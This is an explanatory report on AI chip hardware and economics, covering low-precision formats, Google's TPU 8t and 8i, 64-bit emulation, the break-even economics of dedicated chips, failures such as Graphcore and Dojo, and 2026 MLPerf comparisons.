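| 16-bit floating point | 2,250 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| 64-bit floating point | 37 | 1.2 | 33 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 22 |

The B300 is a version of the B200 with a different mix of arithmetic units. Nvidia raised its 4-bit speed by 56% and cut its 8-bit integer and 64-bit speeds by about 97%. Eight-bit integers were the main format of Google's first TPU, so the cuts affected even a format that engineers had chosen for neural networks within the previous decade. Nvidia's next design, Rubin, almost tripled the memory bandwidth.

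Shorter formats also reduce the load on memory, but a 4-bit floating-point number can take only 15 values, from −6 to 6. Software therefore stores each block of numbers with a scale that multiplies them. If the largest weight in a block is 0.06, a scale of 0.01 fits it exactly. But if the block also contains a weight of 6, the scale must rise to 1, and the other weights all round to zero.

Giving each small block of numbers its own scale limits the damage to one block. Dally describes a test chip that did this for 4-bit integers, in blocks of 16 to 64. The extra scales raised the chip's energy use by 0.8%, and the loss of accuracy on BERT, an early language model, was negligible.

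Demand for fast memory has also affected the supply of chips. According to *Data Insights*, a series of short reports from the research group Epoch AI, high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor limited AI chip production in 2025, while the processor dies did not.

### Separate chips for training and inference

In April 2026 Google announced two TPUs in one generation, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives their specifications, and the fifth row applies the roofline rule to them.

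| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| Memory on the chip itself | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | 12,600 | 10,100 |
| Operations per byte at the corner | 1,930 | 1,170 |
| Most chips in one linked group | 9,600 | 1,152 |

One byte holds two 4-bit weights, and each weight is used in two operations per token. The 8t therefore needs to process about 480 tokens at once to reach its peak speed, and the 8i about 290. Training batches are easily that large, and Google even gave the 8t slower memory than its predecessor, Ironwood.

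The 8t and 8i also differ in how their chips are linked. The 8t uses a torus, a three-dimensional grid in which each row wraps round to its own start. In a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, a message to the farthest chip takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps. A torus suits ordinary training, where chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours. A mixture-of-experts model may have to send a token to any chip, so Google linked the 8i's chips in a way that lets a message reach any of them in at most seven steps.

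Google also tripled the memory on the 8i chip itself, to hold the key-value cache. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat writes that this keeps a model's "active working set entirely on-chip". For a large model, this is possible only if many chips share the cache. LLaMA 3-70B's cache takes 160 kibibytes per token, so about 2,400 tokens would fill the memory on one 8i chip.

The 8t is meant for training and the 8i for inference, but both chips can do either. A later addition, the 8tx, is meant for secure inference and small-scale training. According to Gupta and Mugazambi, performance per dollar improves over Ironwood by up to 2.7 times for training on the 8t and by up to 80% for inference on the 8i. In mid-November 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page still listed the whole generation as "coming soon".

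Chip designers also have to predict the workload they are designing for. Vahdat says that hardware takes much longer to develop than software, and that Google foresaw the growth in demand for inference several years before these chips.

### The growth in demand

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly sixfold. They see some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of Rubin, its next generation, by the end of July.

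These figures are for new chips only. By January 2026, total sales had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. At their peak 8-bit speed, that many H100s could do all the arithmetic used to train GPT-3 in about ten seconds.

Epoch AI converts chips to H100 equivalents by their peak 8-bit speed, which leaves out improvements in memory and the links between chips. In November 2026, it reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold over a year while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold, which suggests that these improvements matter.

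Companies have become the main customers for very large machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and describes a shift from "tools for science to industrial machines". The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips and hardware worth $7 billion.

### The loss of 64-bit arithmetic

Climate models, fluid simulations and many other scientific programs use 64-bit floating-point numbers, which are accurate to about 16 decimal digits, because small rounding errors can build up over a long calculation. Neural networks do not need this much precision, and in Dally's figures a 32-bit floating-point multiplier is 4.7 times the size of a 16-bit one.

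Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, was the first of Nvidia's high-end generations in which 64-bit speed fell, according to *Performance and Numerical Aspects of Decompositional Factorizations with FP64 Floating-Point Emulation* (2025). The B300 then lost nearly all of the remaining 64-bit speed. Yet by January 2026 it made up most of the AI computing capacity that Nvidia was selling. Rubin recovers much of the loss but is slightly slower than the B200 at 64 bits, despite having almost three times the memory bandwidth. AMD has made a similar cut, from 78.6 trillion 64-bit operations a second on its MI355X to 5 trillion on the MI455X.

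Scientists have responded by emulating 64-bit matrix multiplication on the low-precision units, usually with the Ozaki scheme, which has two versions. The first splits long numbers into short pieces, as in long multiplication. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678 with two-digit arithmetic, a computer can calculate 12×56, 12×78, 34×56 and 34×78, shift the results into place and add them. Full 64-bit accuracy takes seven or eight pieces per number, and therefore dozens of low-precision matrix multiplications.

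The second version uses remainders. For example, 23 and 31 leave remainders of 2 and 3 when divided by 7, 1 and 9 when divided by 11, and 10 and 5 when divided by 13. Multiplying each pair and taking the remainder again with the same divisor gives 6, 9 and 11. The only whole number below 7×11×13 = 1,001 with those three remainders is 713, which is 23×31. Each divisor needs one small multiplication. Uchino and colleagues calculate that 64-bit accuracy with 8-bit integers requires at least 14 divisors.

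Nvidia's cuts to 8-bit integer arithmetic then made this version slow on the B300 and Rubin. Uchino and colleagues adapted it to 8-bit floating point, which represents every whole number exactly only from −16 to 16, so they split each remainder in two and do three multiplications for each of 12 divisors. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) has since shown that 4-bit units can also reproduce the integer results exactly.

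How much scientific computing can rely on emulated 64-bit arithmetic is disputed. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) argues that scientific computing does not need 64-bit hardware and that the low-precision units otherwise sit idle. It adds that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission has chosen Ozaki emulation as its fallback for accurate calculations on AI chips. The case for emulation is good for matrix multiplication, where Nvidia rates Rubin at 200 trillion emulated 64-bit operations a second, six times its native 64-bit speed.

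However, most scientific programs do not consist of matrix multiplication. In *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026) estimate that emulation suits less than 10% of scientific computing. Even in those cases, emulation on the MI355X and B200 was faster than ordinary 64-bit arithmetic only for matrices of about 4,096 by 4,096 or larger, and it roughly tripled the memory needed for very large ones.

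Emulated 64-bit arithmetic can also give wrong answers. Świrydowicz and colleagues multiplied the columns of one matrix by widely varying powers of two and divided the matching rows of the other by the same amounts, which leaves the true product unchanged. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic gave the same result as before, but the error in the emulated result grew large as the range of powers widened. This happens because numbers that share a scale with a much larger one lose their digits, which is also the problem with 4-bit weights.

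Defenders of the cuts also argue that memory bandwidth limits most scientific programs, so slower arithmetic should barely slow them down. Świrydowicz and colleagues tested this on 131 pieces of code from 11 scientific applications and benchmarks, and found that memory did limit most of them on the MI355X. But when a chip's arithmetic gets slower and its memory faster, arithmetic becomes the limit for more programs. They project that 64-bit arithmetic would limit about 50 of the 131 on Rubin and about 100 on the MI455X. The researchers work for AMD, which makes the MI455X, so the second figure is unfavourable to their own employer.

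## When does a dedicated chip repay its cost, and why have some failed?

A company that wants its own neural-network chip must pay for the design before it can use a single chip. The bill is the same whether it then makes a thousand chips or a million, so the project pays only above a certain volume:

units needed = design cost ÷ saving per unit

The saving per dedicated chip is the cost of the GPU work it replaces, minus the cost of making and running it.

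Kowatek's *OpenAI's secret weapon against Nvidia dependence takes shape* cites industry experts who told Reuters that designing one version of a leading AI processor could cost up to $500 million, and that supporting software and hardware could double that cost. They were talking about OpenAI's first chip, which may have cost more than $500 million, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia, look away! OpenAI is almost ready to deliver first prototype*.

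xAI's Colossus cost about $35,000 per GPU, including the surrounding hardware. If a dedicated chip did the same work for $25,000, it would save $10,000.

| Saving per chip | Units needed for a $500 million design | Units needed for a $1 billion design |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| $10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| $20,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |

The largest buyers pass these thresholds easily. Amazon has shipped over a million custom chips, according to AI News, though that total covers several designs. OpenAI wants its own chips to supply 10 gigawatts of computing by 2029, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). At 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would take 5 million chips. Even if OpenAI needs five designs at $1 billion each, the design cost would be only $1,000 per chip.

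A company that needs 5,000 chips must save $100,000 on each one to recover $500 million, which is possible only if each chip replaces several GPUs.

### Models that change during the design

Researchers may move on to a different kind of model before the chip arrives, so the saving is less certain than the break-even rule assumes. Engineers send a finished design to a factory for a first production run, a step known as tape-out. It costs tens of millions of dollars and usually takes about six months, and they may have to repeat it if the chip doesn't work, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters*. The chip must then stay useful for years to repay its cost.

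Suppose the models that suit the $25,000 chip go out of use halfway through its life. It has then replaced only $17,500 of GPU work, so its owner has lost $7,500. If the probability of this is q,

expected saving = $10,000 × (1 − q) − $7,500 × q = $10,000 − $17,500 × q

A $500 million design needs about 89,000 units instead of 50,000 if the risk is 25%, and 400,000 if it is 50%. Above 57%, no volume is enough, because each extra chip adds to the expected loss. The calculation assumes that the GPU would have stayed useful throughout, which is the reason to pay $10,000 more for it.

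Faster design reduces the risk that models will change before a chip is ready. Google's first TPU took 15 months, and OpenAI reports that its Jalapeño chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, partly because OpenAI's own models sped up the work. In August 2026 the start-up Architect Labs announced that its AI system had designed and verified an accelerator in under two weeks from a specification written by two engineers. That accelerator runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture, so the project avoided the cost of a tape-out. Faster design does not remove the risk that models will change after the chip is in the data centre.

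### Thompson and Spanuth on general-purpose computing

A dedicated chip also has to stay ahead of general chips, which keep improving. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, argue that whether specialisation pays depends largely on how fast general chips improve.

For decades, sales of general processors paid for better chips, which attracted new buyers. Not every general technology sustains such a cycle. In the 1910s, the Hamilton-Beach Company sold an $11.50 electric motor that households could attach to various appliances, when a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35. But motors improved too slowly for one design to suit every appliance, so manufacturers ended up fitting each appliance with its own. These motors now differ widely in power, with a modern blender's 350 times as powerful as a hand-held fan's.

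Thompson and Spanuth report that processors' performance per dollar rose 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, but less than 10% a year after 2008. The catch-up times in the table come from simple compounding, and the units come from Thompson and Spanuth's model, which compares one specialised chip with a series of improving general ones.

| Lead of the specialised chip | Years until general chips catch up, at 48% a year | At 8% a year | Units needed, at 48% a year | At 8% a year |
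|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.8 | 9 | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |
| 100× | 12 | 60 | 83,000 | 15,000 |

They put the fixed cost of a leading-edge specialised chip at about $80 million in 2018, so a $500 million design would have to sell several times as many units to break even. Even so, when general chips improve more slowly, a specialised chip with even a modest lead keeps it long enough to repay the chip's cost.

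Thompson and Spanuth expect the shift to specialised chips to reinforce itself. As users switch, general chips lose revenue and improve even more slowly, which encourages more users to switch. Rising costs add to this effect: of the 25 companies that made cutting-edge chips around 2000, only three were still investing enough to do so by 2018. Those left in the "slow lane" would be users with too little demand, calculations that change too often, or problems that gain little from special circuits, such as databases. The loss of 64-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's B300 fits this prediction, except that the scientists who needed it fell behind on GPUs.

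That exception matters because Thompson and Spanuth count GPUs as specialised chips. Their argument explains the move from CPUs to GPUs well, but a new dedicated chip now has to beat the GPU, whose improvement has not slowed. Dally calculated a thousandfold rise in inference speed, which works out at almost 90% a year. At that rate, a twofold lead disappears in about 13 months. A chip that takes three years to develop must be designed to run 6.6 times as fast as the GPU on sale when the project begins, just to match the GPU on sale when the project ends.

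These are peak speeds per chip, and GPUs also became more expensive, so performance per dollar rose more slowly. A company that keeps releasing new dedicated chips can keep its lead, as Google has tried to do. Recovering the cost is hardest for a start-up that can afford only one design.

### Lu's model of specialisation

A company with enough volume to justify a dedicated chip must still decide how specialised to make it. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (Lu, 2026) adapts Amdahl's law to this question. Under the original law, if a fraction P of a job can run in parallel on N processors, the speed-up is 1 ÷ ((1 − P) + P/N). If P is 90%, adding processors can never make the job more than ten times as fast.

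Lu instead divides a fixed amount of hardware between specialised and programmable circuits. A share x goes to specialised logic, which is R times as efficient as programmable logic at the work it can do. A share S of the workload keeps producing better results with more computation, and the rest does not. In computer graphics, for example, more computation adds little once a program has worked out which objects are visible at each pixel, but it can keep improving the output of a neural network that cleans up noisy images.

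The work that has stopped gaining can use all the hardware. Its speed is (1 − x) from the programmable part plus R × x from the specialised part, or 1 + (R − 1)x in total. Lu assumes that the S share can use only the programmable part. Adding the two times gives

T(x) = (1 − S) ÷ (1 + (R − 1)x) + S ÷ (1 − x)

With no specialised hardware, T is 1. Moving a tiny amount of hardware to specialised logic saves time in proportion to (1 − S)(R − 1) and costs time in proportion to S. The move therefore pays only if

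S < 1 − 1/R

Take R = 10 and S = 0.5. The best x is 1/6. The first part of the work takes 0.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.2 and the second takes 0.5 ÷ (5/6) = 0.6, so the total is 0.8 and the job takes 20% less time. Other values of S give very different answers for the same tenfold advantage:

| Share that keeps gaining (S) | Best share of specialised hardware (x) | Time compared with no specialisation |
|---|---|---|
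| 0.1 | 44% | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 5% | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 1.00 |

At S = 0.95, specialised logic would need to be more than 20 times as efficient to justify giving it any space. Lu adds a limit on memory bandwidth, which lowers the optimal share of specialised hardware but does not change the threshold.

The threshold depends on the assumption that specialised logic cannot speed up the S share. If specialised logic could run that share at Q times the efficiency of programmable logic, the second term would become S ÷ (1 + (Q − 1)x). Lu's model is the case where Q is zero. If Q is above 1, both terms shrink as x grows, so the threshold disappears and the best chip is entirely specialised. Even a Q of 0.5 raises the threshold for R = 10 from 90% to about 95%.

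Matrix units have a Q well above 1. Language models improve with more computation, most of which is matrix multiplication, and the H100's tensor cores do it about seven times as fast as the chip's ordinary units. Lu accounts for this by treating the TPU's matrix arithmetic as a broad, programmable base that suits many models. That description is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on which circuits one calls programmable. Lu also gives no measured values of S or R for a real chip.

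The model is therefore a much stronger argument against circuits built for one neural network, or for one feature of a network, than against TPUs. It also leaves out design costs and sales, which decided several of the cases below.

### Neural chips around 1990

Engineers were building dedicated neural-network chips about 25 years before the first TPU. Intel announced ETANN in 1989. It had 64 neurons, stored 10,240 weights as electrical charge, and could do about 2 billion multiply-accumulates a second. Bell Labs followed with ANNA, which used six bits for each weight and three for each neuron's output. ANNA could read about 1,000 handwritten characters a second. Its error rate was around 5%, essentially the same as when the network ran in 32-bit arithmetic.

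ANNA worked, and it was particularly good at convolutional networks, the type that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. But hardly anyone needed such a chip. Hwang (2018) recounts in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that most computer scientists regarded neural networks as a niche subject until fairly recently. A chip with few buyers cannot spread its design cost over many sales. Ordinary processors were also improving by 48% a year, fast enough to erase a tenfold lead in about six years.

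ETANN also had technical limits. It needed an ordinary computer to calculate its weight changes during training, and its memory was so small that AlexNet's 60 million weights would have filled nearly 6,000 ETANN chips. Neither ETANN nor ANNA led to a lasting product line. Both lacked the volume that existed by the time Google planned its first TPU.

### Graphcore, Gaudi and Dojo

More recent failures happened in a booming market, so lack of demand for neural networks cannot explain them.

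Graphcore, a British company founded in 2016, put its chips' fast memory on the processor itself. The version it announced in 2020 had 1,472 cores and 900 MB of this memory. That was plenty for ResNet-50, an image network whose weights take up about 50 MB at 16 bits. But customers then turned to large language models, which needed far more memory. In a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights, the weights alone would fill 78 of these chips. Graphcore's systems could also use ordinary memory chips, but these were far slower.

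Chips that rely on on-chip memory can still succeed. Groq, an American start-up, also took this approach and spread each model over many chips. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology for a reported $20 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). By then there was a large market for very fast inference.

Graphcore sold too few chips to cover its costs. In 2022 it had revenue of $2.7 million and a pre-tax loss of $204.6 million. At an assumed price of $10,000 per chip, that revenue equals 270 chips, but a design of this kind needs to sell tens of thousands to repay its cost. The Japanese investment group SoftBank bought the company in July 2024 and kept it as a subsidiary.

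Intel's Gaudi had neither of these problems. Intel acquired it in 2019 by buying Habana, the maker of the Goya chip, for about $2 billion. Gaudi 3, released in 2024, suited language models. Its 128 GB of memory had a bandwidth of 3.7 terabytes a second, slightly higher than the H100's. Yet in October 2024 Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, told investors that Gaudi would miss its modest target of $500 million in sales that year. He blamed the move between chip generations and software that customers found hard to use.

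Intel lost $18.8 billion in 2024, which made it harder to fund a slow campaign to win over developers. In January 2025 it decided not to sell Falcon Shores, the planned successor to Gaudi. That October it announced Crescent Island, a data-centre GPU for AI, with samples due to reach customers in the second half of 2026. Of the three cases, Gaudi is the best evidence that a chip with competitive hardware can fail because of weak software.

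Tesla built Dojo to train the networks that drive its cars, mainly on video. Each chip had 440 MB of its own memory and reached larger memory only through separate interface cards, so Dojo had some of the same weakness with large models as Graphcore's chips. Because Tesla was its own customer, it did not have to persuade outside programmers to use Dojo, but it did have to write its own compiler.

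Dojo's decisive problem seems to have been low volume. Tesla was also designing chips for its cars, which it makes by the million, and a chip used in both cars and data centres spreads its design cost over many more units. In August 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, closed the Dojo team, saying that the company should not divide its resources between two very different designs. In January 2026 he said that Tesla would resume work on a third version of Dojo because its next car chip was well advanced. This quick reversal suggests that Tesla's priorities mattered at least as much as any technical defect.

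### CUDA as a switching cost

Gaudi's customers had to give up CUDA, the programming tools and libraries that Nvidia first released in 2007 for general-purpose computing on its GPUs. Most developers use CUDA indirectly, by describing a network in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls Nvidia's libraries for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between chips. A rival chip needs its own fast version of every operation in a customer's model. If one is missing, the customer's engineers must write it or run that step on a slower processor while the rest of the chip is idle.

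Poor software can make a chip slow even when everything runs on it, as happened in Ding and colleagues' tests. A customer who moves to a new chip gives up years of tuning and engineers' knowledge of how to find faults on Nvidia's GPUs.

A chip company pays the design cost once, but every customer has to pay to switch to the new chip. If moving a company's models takes 40 engineers one year, at $500,000 each, switching costs $20 million. If each chip then saves $10,000, a company that buys 2,000 chips breaks even, while one that buys 200 loses $18 million. A chip could therefore attract few customers even if it is better value than a GPU before switching costs.

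This favours companies that design chips for their own services. They pay for the software once and save money on every chip, whereas a start-up has to make the saving exceed the cost for each customer separately. OpenAI used Nvidia chips for almost all its training and inference before Jalapeño, so it still has to pay to switch, but it can spread that cost over millions of chips. Hock Tan, the chief executive of Broadcom, told Axios that leading AI companies should not depend on somebody else's GPUs. Broadcom is OpenAI's partner in designing Jalapeño, so Tan has a commercial interest in that advice.

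### Chips for one architecture or one model

Etched and Taalas set out to specialise much further than Google or Intel. According to Deutscher's *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (2026), Etched began in 2021 with a plan for chips that would each suit specific AI models, then switched to inference chips that support many model designs. The change fits Lu's argument against narrow chips, though Etched may also have wanted to reach more customers.

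Etched's main technical claim is now that its arithmetic circuits run at less than half the voltage of most accelerators. Unlike its earlier claim, this one doesn't depend on a particular kind of model. The energy a digital circuit uses to switch rises roughly with the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts that energy by about three quarters. The chip can then do more arithmetic before it overheats. Etched has not disclosed how its circuits stay reliable at that voltage. It also designed its own links between chips, which complete some tasks more than five times as fast as rivals' links, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Deutscher cites.

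Etched had signed sales contracts worth $1 billion by June 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia rival Etched raises $800M with backing from Jane Street*). If half of that is left after manufacturing costs, it would pay for one $500 million design but leave nothing for software or the next chip. In July the trading firm Jane Street installed the first Etched rack, three years after work on it began. In August Etched raised another $700 million at a $21 billion valuation. Jane Street led that round, so Etched's first customer is also one of its main investors, and its order isn't independent evidence of demand. Etched has avoided Graphcore's shortage of money, but it has only just begun to deliver chips.

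Taalas went to the opposite extreme and built one model's weights into the circuits of the chip. Its first chip, HC1, runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights, and no other base model. *The path to ubiquitous AI*, by the company's co-founder Bajic, reports about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. HC1 does not have to fetch its weights from memory, whereas an ordinary chip using 8-bit weights would have to read 136 terabytes a second to match that speed, about 40 times the bandwidth of an H100.

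Taalas said this was 73 times the speed of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, at a tenth of the power. The comparison is for one user, and batching would narrow the gap in total output. HC1 is also less accurate than the same model on a GPU, because Taalas stored the weights in three and six bits. The second-generation chip, HC2, uses standard 4-bit numbers.

Each new model needs a new chip, but Taalas has reduced that cost in two ways. Only two of the chip's more than 100 manufacturing layers differ from one model to the next, according to SiliconANGLE, and Taalas says it can turn a new model into hardware in two months. Customers can also adjust the model's behaviour with small sets of extra weights that the chip stores separately. Bajic says the first product cost $30 million and took a team of 24 people. If each chip saved $10,000, 3,000 chips would recover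 the $30 million.

Whether the chip repays its cost then depends mainly on how long the model stays useful. If a company replaces its model every year and waits two months for each new chip, it gets ten months of work from a chip, against perhaps four years from a GPU. For the same amount of work per month, the hard-wired chip's purchase price must therefore be no more than about a fifth of the GPU's. Bajic claims that HC1 costs a twentieth as much to build as competing hardware. That would be well below a fifth, provided the advantage holds when the GPU serves many users.

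A harder limit is the size and quality of the model. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024, and the model was well behind the best ones by the time HC1 appeared in February 2026, as Bajic acknowledges. HC2 is meant for models of about 20 billion weights. Many of the best open models are far larger, so Taalas would have to split them across multiple chips, each with its own pattern of weights.

AMD bought Taalas in November 2026 for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on certain conditions (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). AMD plans to combine Taalas's technology with its Instinct GPUs (AMD, 2026). This is close to the mixed system in Lu's model, which uses hard-wired chips for stable work and programmable ones for work that keeps changing. For example, a small hard-wired model could draft tokens for a larger model on a GPU to check.

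### The factoring of RSA-896

GPU owners can also put their chips to uses that nobody planned when they bought them. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number into its two primes. Until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number that anyone had publicly factored was 829 bits long, a record set in 2020. That month, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's Devin agent, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

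In both cases, AI agents adapted existing open-source software to GPUs and ran it on idle machines. Factoring has little in common with running a neural network. An HC1 could not factor numbers at all, and a chip made up mainly of matrix units would be poorly suited to much of the work.

A dedicated factoring machine would have been faster for the same money, and cryptographers have designed some. In 2003 Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer published TWIRL, a design for a machine they expected to complete the main step of factoring a 1,024-bit number within a year for about $10 million, excluding development. Nobody is publicly known to have built it. Few people need to factor more than a handful of such numbers, so the design cost would be spread over very few chips, whereas other work had already paid for the GPUs.

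The break-even rule should include the value of spare capacity of this kind. If a $35,000 GPU would otherwise be idle for a tenth of its life, and its owner can fill that time with equally valuable work, its flexibility is worth $3,500. A dedicated chip that cannot do the extra work then saves $6,500 instead of $10,000, and a $500 million design needs about 77,000 units to break even instead of 50,000. Flexibility is worth less if the extra work is less valuable, and close to nothing for a company whose chips are always busy with one kind of model.

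In the same episode, however, coding agents moved specialist software to a new kind of chip in weeks. Architect Labs' system designed the circuits for its accelerator and also wrote the low-level programs. If agents can do the same for models that now depend on CUDA, the $20 million move in the earlier example could cost far less, and smaller customers could afford to leave Nvidia.

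## How do dedicated chips and GPUs compare in use today?

It makes sense for a customer to leave Nvidia only if another chip does the same work for less money. Most of the main chips of 2026 have similar rated speeds at 8-bit precision, though Amazon's Trainium3 is slower and the newest GPUs from Nvidia and AMD are several times faster. The speeds below are in trillions of operations per second.

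| Chip | Type | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | GPU | 4,500 | 14,000 | 288 | 7.7 |
| Nvidia Rubin | GPU | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 | 22 |
| AMD MI355X | GPU | 5,000 | 10,100 | 288 | 8 |
| AMD MI455X | GPU | 20,000 | 40,000 | 432 | 19.6 |
| Google Ironwood | Dedicated | 4,614 | none | 192 | 7.4 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | Dedicated | 2,517 | 2,517 | 144 | 4.9 |
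| Microsoft Maia 200 | Dedicated | 5,000 | 10,000 | 216 | 7 |
| Meta MTIA 400 | Dedicated | 6,000 | 18,000 | 288 | 9.2 |

The Nvidia speeds are the ones Uchino and colleagues list, and the AMD figures are the company's own. Most of the figures for the four dedicated chips come from Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). It gives the MTIA 400's bandwidth in terabits a second, but the unit must be terabytes, because in terabits the figure would be only a third of the H100's bandwidth.

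### Why peak figures mislead

Which chip is faster depends on the number format. Ironwood and the B300 are equally fast at 8 bits, but the B300 is three times as fast for a model that works well at 4 bits. Some quoted peak speeds, including the H100's, assume that half the weights are zero.

Chips also differ in utilisation, the share of peak arithmetic that a program achieves. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that TPUs reach about 90% on transformers and GPUs reach 70% to 80%. At those rates, Ironwood would do about 4,150 trillion 8-bit operations a second, while a Blackwell GPU with a peak of 5,000 trillion would do 3,500 to 4,000 trillion. Both utilisation estimates look high for real work, since Meta reported 38% to 43% when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s.

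Prices are also hard to compare. Google rents out its older TPU v6e for $2.70 an hour, so a chip rented continuously would bring in about $95,000 over four years. That revenue has to cover the chip, electricity, building and network, and it includes Google's profit. For its own services, Google pays Nvidia's profit on a GPU but not on a TPU. On that basis, Google estimates that the total cost of an Ironwood chip is about 44% lower than that of Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell system. Cloud customers benefit only to the extent that Google passes on the saving.

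Whether Trainium3 is better value than Nvidia's GB200 depends on what the estimated GB200 price covers. SemiAnalysis puts Trainium3 at $20,000 to $25,000 and a GB200 at about $53,000, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). If $53,000 buys one Blackwell GPU, Trainium3 provides 19% to 48% more peak 8-bit arithmetic and 35% to 69% more memory bandwidth per dollar. But Nvidia also uses the name GB200 for a module with two GPUs and a CPU. If the price covers the whole module, Nvidia's hardware provides more of both per dollar.

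### MLPerf results

MLPerf, a set of tests from the industry group MLCommons, is the closest thing to a common benchmark. Its training tests measure how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed level of accuracy. The times are short because a model reaches that level before it is fully trained.

| Round | Model | System | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Llama 3.1 405B | More than 5,000 Blackwell GPUs | 10 |
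| June 2026 | Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192 GB200 GPUs | 7.07 |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 671B | 8,192 GB300 GPUs | 2.02 |
| November 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 671B | 1,024 GB300 GPUs | 8.03 |
| November 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 671B | 1,024 Rubin GPUs | 4.14 |

The June results come from 快科技's *MLPerf 6.0训练榜单公布* (2026), and the latest results come from Nvidia (2026). A GB300 system contains B300 GPUs. With eight times as many B300 GPUs, DeepSeek-V3 trained only four times as fast, although the software may also have changed between the two rounds. Comparisons between chips therefore need systems of the same size.

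Rubin's measured gains over the B300 are also smaller than its gains in peak performance. Its peak is 3.9 times the B300's at 8-bit precision and 2.5 times at 4-bit, and its bandwidth is 2.9 times the B300's. Across the seven training tests in November, each Rubin GPU did between 1.4 and 2 times as much work as a B300. Rubin is new, so better software may narrow the difference.

Nvidia's platform was the only one with results on all seven MLPerf Training tests, according to *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026). It also accounted for 80% of the entries in the closed division, where every entrant must train the same model in the same way. Google published ten results in that round, some on its own Ironwood chips and some on Nvidia GPUs (Google, 2026). AMD entered in June, but none of its training systems had more than eight GPUs, according to *MLPerf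 Training v6.0* (Schilling, 2026).

Published accounts of the 2026 rounds include no results for Trainium3, Maia 200 or MTIA. Microsoft's entry in June ran on Nvidia GPUs. Companies may keep their chips out because they perform poorly, or because a company that uses its chips only in its own data centres has little to gain from advertising their speed. The second explanation fits Amazon, which entered Trainium3 in an outside test in November 2026 as it was preparing to sell the chips.

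MLPerf's inference tests are less one-sided. In the September 2026 round, a cluster of 512 AMD MI355X GPUs had the highest output on DeepSeek R1, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 entries used up to 288 GPUs, so AMD's lead may come from the size of its cluster. AMD also beat the GB200 on Llama 2 70B, while the GB300 led on GPT-OSS 120B among systems with 8 and 72 GPUs. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs was 95% faster than the GB300. Software alone had made Nvidia's existing hardware up to 1.6 times as fast since the previous round, matching some of Rubin's gains in training.

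Koparkar reports a much bigger jump on MLPerf Endpoints, a new test of how well systems serve AI agents, where Nvidia's throughput per watt rose more than tenfold in one generation. A chip about twice as fast on the other tests could show such a gain if the two systems were compared at a response speed that the older one could barely reach.

### Outside tests of Ironwood and Trainium3

SemiAnalysis runs its own inference benchmark, InferenceX. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) says it is the only inference benchmark that covers Ironwood, Trainium3, OpenAI's Jalapeño, Rubin and AMD's GPUs. InferenceX plots a curve for each system instead of giving it a single score, to show the trade-off between total output and speed for each user.

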